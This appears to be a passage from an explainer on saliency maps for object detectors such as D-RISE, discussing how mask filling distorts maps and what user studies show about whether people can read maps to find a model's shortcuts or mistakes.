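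Filling hidden cells with black can't measure the effect of a cell that is already black. Suppose the tennis player wears black leggings in front of a black banner, so that the "legs" cell contains only black pixels. The detector may classify the dark area under the torso as legs and extend the box downwards. Hiding the cell leaves the image unchanged, so the legs get a value of 0. With a white filling, the same cell could get a large value.

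Deletion and insertion have the same problem, since they also have to replace the missing pixels with something. If a map follows a person's outline closely, removing its highest values leaves a person-shaped hole. A detector might recognise the hole as a person, which would make a good map look bad. And if the test uses the same filling that was used to produce the map, it can't show that the filling was a poor choice.

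*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes two attempts to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. The first removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from all the training images, retrains the network so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar, and measures how much accuracy it loses. In that benchmark, several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking. However, the retrained network isn't the one that the maps explained, and later work showed that filling the gaps with one fixed value can still distort the results. The second approach fills the gaps with more natural values. ROAD, for example, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours.

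More natural fillings also have problems. Blurring a person's torso may leave enough of its shape for the detector to find it. A generative model can replace the torso with plausible background, but it may generate another torso instead.

Hiding less of the image also makes the copies more like the images the detector was trained on. The MathWorks example leaves 85% of the cells visible. Users of D-RISE can check how the filling affects the map by making it again with the hidden cells grey or blurred. Using the same masks both times ensures that any change comes from the filling and not from sampling error. If the player stays magenta and the court changes from green to yellow, the filling probably produced some of the colour on the court.

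### Do maps just follow what stands out?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that many maps mainly highlight whatever is visually prominent, whether or not it helps the network classify the image. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, and the last version had no watermark.

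They first checked what the classifiers had learned. The table gives the probability that a classifier correctly ranks a random photograph of one animal against a random photograph of the other. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
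| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The classifiers in the top row clearly relied on the watermark, because their accuracy dropped when it stopped being a clue. Those in the middle row did about equally well everywhere.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods that trace a network's output back to its input: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They divided the average value in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, however the classifier had been trained.

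The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or had appeared equally on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. Someone looking at the maps would therefore have had almost no chance of telling which classifier had learned the shortcut.

One objection is that the watermark did change the output of the classifiers that never saw one in training. In the table, their performance falls from 0.898 to 0.871 when a watermark appears. A map that highlights the watermark is then correct about what influenced the network, even though the watermark carries no information about cats and dogs. The classifiers in the middle row may also have used the watermark, to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues say that if so, these classifiers should show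 more importance on the watermark than those that had never seen one, but they found the opposite. However, an unfamiliar watermark may strongly influence a classifier for other reasons, so all three kinds of classifier could depend on it to some extent.

Their experiment with reversed colours is harder to dismiss. They reversed the pixel values in the same photographs, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new classifiers, which were about as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same in two of the three versions of the training data. The photographs contained the same information, so the change must come from how the methods treat large and small numbers. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a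 blank image. If the blank image is all 0s, a pixel close to 0 gets almost no importance, however much the network uses it.

A second study changed the overall lightness of 30,000 COCO images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

Clark and colleagues used only one kind of classifier and left every method on its default settings. They didn't control the information in the animals, and accept that an animal may get at least as much importance as the watermark. They tested neither detectors nor masking methods, so their numbers don't apply to D-RISE. A bright logo on a tennis shirt gains value in a D-RISE map only if hiding it changes the match score. D-RISE may still favour bright areas if it fills hidden areas with black, because hiding a white shirt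 then alters the image much more than hiding black shorts.

Clark and colleagues also warn that planted cues which stand out visually can make a method look better than it is, and a blue dot on a fire hydrant stands out. Their design would work as a control. One could train a second detector on images with the dots on random objects, then compare the two detectors' D-RISE maps for the same photograph of a hydrant. If the dot is warm only for the detector that learned to use it, its prominence can't explain the warm colour.

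## What people conclude from coloured maps

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on detectors and also had people judge its maps. For the human study, they chose 242 objects that both YOLOv3 (55.3% mean average precision on COCO) and the much weaker YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1%) had detected correctly. For each object, crowd workers saw the target box and two D-RISE maps, one from each detector, and judged which explanation was more reasonable. According to the supplementary material, the detectors were randomly labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2", so the workers could not tell which was stronger.

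Thirty-two workers gave 1,210 responses, five per object. They preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the weaker detector's in 27.4%. They presumably had no preference in the remaining 22.4%.

People could therefore see a difference between the two detectors' maps. But the workers could not know what either detector relied on, so they could only compare each map with their own idea of what a detector should use. If the weaker detector found tennis players mainly by their rackets, a correct map would have its strongest colour on the racket, and many workers would call it unreasonable. They would probably prefer a wrong map with its colour on the player. The result shows which maps look better to people, but not whether people can tell from a map what a detector relies on.

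### Other studies with detectors

Zhao and Chan repeated the comparison with ODAM maps from two versions of FCOS that were closer in accuracy (36.6% and 42.3%). For 120 objects that both versions detected, people found the more accurate version's map more trustworthy in 38.2% of responses and the other's in 28.6%.

They also had 40 people rank maps from four methods by how reasonable an insight each gave into the detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the 1,200 responses, D-RISE in 35.1% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%. This ranking has the same weakness, because the participants didn't know how the detector had found the object. ODAM and D-RISE scored almost the same on the deletion test, although ODAM did clearly better on the insertion test. Participants may have preferred ODAM partly because its maps are cleaner.

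Their user study with crowd photographs is more informative because participants had to identify which person the detector had found, a task with a right answer. Participants were more confident with the maps they read more accurately, giving average confidence ratings of 4.6 for ODAM, 2.4 for D-RISE and 1.7 for Grad-CAM. So they noticed when a map was hard to use. However, a map can show which person the detector found without showing everything the detector used.

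People can easily name the coloured object if the map fits it closely. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and chose the class the model was focusing on, without seeing the text prompt used to produce the map. One map that fitted its object very well served as an attention check, and 98% of participants got it right.

A study of person detection for trains shows how much readers infer beyond what they see. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) placed transparent red ellipses over people by hand instead of using a real detector, and labelled the result "This is what the AI has attended to." In the first experiment, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. An instruction video had told them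 that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

When every person was red, the average rating was 95.0. It fell to 66.2 if the AI missed people who were hard to see, and to 53.9 if it missed people in plain view. The position of the missed person had the largest effect. When the missed person was hard to see, the rating was 36.3 if they were close by on the tracks and 81.9 if they were far away and clear of the train.

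People close to the camera also look larger, so a miss may seem less excusable. But size can't explain the whole difference, because the detector still earned 68.6 when it missed someone equally close but outside the train's path. The participants evidently judged the detector partly on danger, despite the instructions, but they mentioned danger in only 7.3% of their written explanations.

The ellipses had no colour gradients, so the experiment can't show how people read magenta or green on a saliency map. It does suggest that telling readers what a detector can and can't do may not stop them from judging it by other standards.

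### Classifiers, with and without maps

To find out whether a saliency map helps, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without one. Most such experiments use image classifiers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which had this kind of comparison. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found that maps made people do worse. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could report different outcomes for different conditions. They don't measure how large the effects were.

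Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which participants learned to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar types of leaf, but they did not help people predict when it would confuse two similar species of fox. Müller suggests this was because the maps for correct and incorrect answers looked too much alike. A map can show that a classifier used the fox's head, but not how the head affected its answer.

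Maps most consistently helped people find biases. In experiments, maps made people more likely to report that a classifier relied on an unintended cue. Professional developers told interviewers that they used maps to spot unreasonable attention and form hypotheses about it. Maps led to more realistic judgements of classifiers with spurious cues, but not of classifiers trained on wrong labels or tested on unfamiliar kinds of images. With those faults, participants tended to ignore the map and rely on the predicted label.

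If this carries over to detectors, a saliency map should be most useful for showing that a detector relies on something separate from the person, such as a racket. It should be less useful when a detector mistakes a bird for a person, because the colour would be on the bird whether or not the detector made that mistake.

Maps can also do harm. Müller cites a study of medical images in which maps led experts to see disease in healthy patients, and another in which people were worse at guessing a classifier's wrong answers with maps than without. In other studies, maps made people agree with a classifier more often without making them more accurate.

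### A cue that nobody mentioned

Someone who already suspects that a detector relies on rackets knows where to look on a saliency map. Revealing a cue that the reader hasn't thought of is a harder test of the map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before.

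The participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers worked normally, and others relied on a cue that the researchers had planted in the training images. One randomly chosen group heard beforehand that there might be such cues, and the other did not.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

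| What participants saw | Not told: normal classifier | Not told: relies on cue | Told: normal classifier | Told: relies on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had not been told about the cues, because the typical participant in that group never rejected the faulty classifier. Only TCAV led to a rejection, and only among participants who had been told.

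The table also suggests that the maps raised some doubt about the faulty classifier. Without maps, participants who hadn't been told about the cues gave both classifiers a 4. With SmoothGrad maps, they gave the faulty one a 3, a result the paper reports as statistically significant. That doubt would help a developer who then investigates, but it wouldn't be enough to keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital. Müller's review counts two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that maps help find biases, though it notes that the team considered the maps' value limited.

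The choice of photographs also limits what a reader can discover. One of the planted cues was a small text tag. A map can't colour a tag that isn't in the photograph, so a developer who looks only at ordinary images may never see a warning. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and making the map for the class associated with it, but both steps require the developer to suspect the cue already.

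Even warm colours on the tag would not have shown that the classifier relied on it, because the maps also tended to highlight the tag for classifiers that didn't. A blurred background, another of the planted cues, was even harder to detect because it has no distinct spot for a reader to notice.

### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 950 online participants for 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the map.

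The participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes.

Every group saw maps, because the names were hidden and there would otherwise have been nothing to judge. People may already expect a classifier to be right most of the time, and the maps may have added little to that expectation.

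In an experiment reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people had to recognise deceptive texts with the help of a machine's predictions. Highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in the predictions, though highlighting words the machine had found important increased it more. Some of the trust therefore came from seeing any explanation. A saliency map made with too few masks could have a similar effect, since it looks just as definite as a better one, but the size of that effect can't be inferred from a study of text.

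Kim and colleagues also used a task that makes it harder for participants to simply accept what they are shown. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and were asked which was correct. On bird photographs, the maps helped mainly when the classifier was right. Participants then chose correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 26.4% when the classifier was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

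Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was on average 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Giving up more accuracy when mistakes are more harmful would make sense if the explanations helped people catch those mistakes, but the results with four maps suggest that the explanations often would not help.

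### Colour where the reader expects it

Readers are more likely to check a saliency map when its colours surprise them. Most people expect a detector to find a tennis player from the player's own pixels, so they accept a map that shows the player in magenta. If the racket is magenta instead, they may repeat the map with new masks or cover the racket. But noise, large mask cells and the black filling can put colour on the player as well as the racket. Microsoft's guide raises the possibility of bias in its two tennis maps only where the colour is unexpected.

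Checking only the surprising maps can make a developer's conclusions less accurate. Suppose a detector relies on the surroundings in 30 of 100 photographs. The maps show strong colour on the surroundings in 15 of those 30, and on the person in the other 15. They also wrongly show strong colour on the surroundings in 10 of the other 70 photographs, so the developer first counts 25 cases. Checking those 25 maps removes the 10 errors but doesn't find the 15 missed cases, so the count falls to 15, further from the correct total of 30.

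A developer who believes every map would conclude that the detector relies on the surroundings in 25 photographs, which is fairly close to the true number, 30. A more careful developer checks those 25 maps, discards the 10 false alarms and arrives at 15. This estimate is further from 30 because the developer has removed the false alarms without looking for the 15 photographs that the maps missed. Checking a random sample of all 100 maps would avoid the problem.

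Experts can have such habits too. Müller describes interviews in which AI developers stopped looking for problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples. People also tended to assume that the highlighted features were relevant if the prediction was correct and irrelevant if it was wrong. A correct "person" detection with colour on the person gives them no reason to question either assumption.

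Direct evidence on whether well-placed colour increases trust is mixed. Müller cites a study in which people tended to infer that an AI was correct when the map highlighted informative areas. But Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map fitted the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. Their participants didn't know the predicted class, whereas a reader of a person map sees the word "person" next to the box and knows where the colour should be.

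Kim and colleagues tried showing participants the true class names with the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the task with four maps fell from 51.2% to 49.2%, perhaps because participants then favoured maps that fitted the named object. But the two-point drop could easily be chance, because each study had 50 participants and their results varied widely.

A better test of person maps would ask participants for a prediction that can be checked by running the detector. One group could see a player's map and say whether the detector would still find the player without the racket. A second group would answer from the photograph and the box alone. The researchers would then remove the racket, run the detector and compare how often each group was right. Neither Petsiuk and colleagues nor Zhao and Chan asked participants for such a prediction, so their results can't show whether a map of a person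 detection improves on the reader's own guess.
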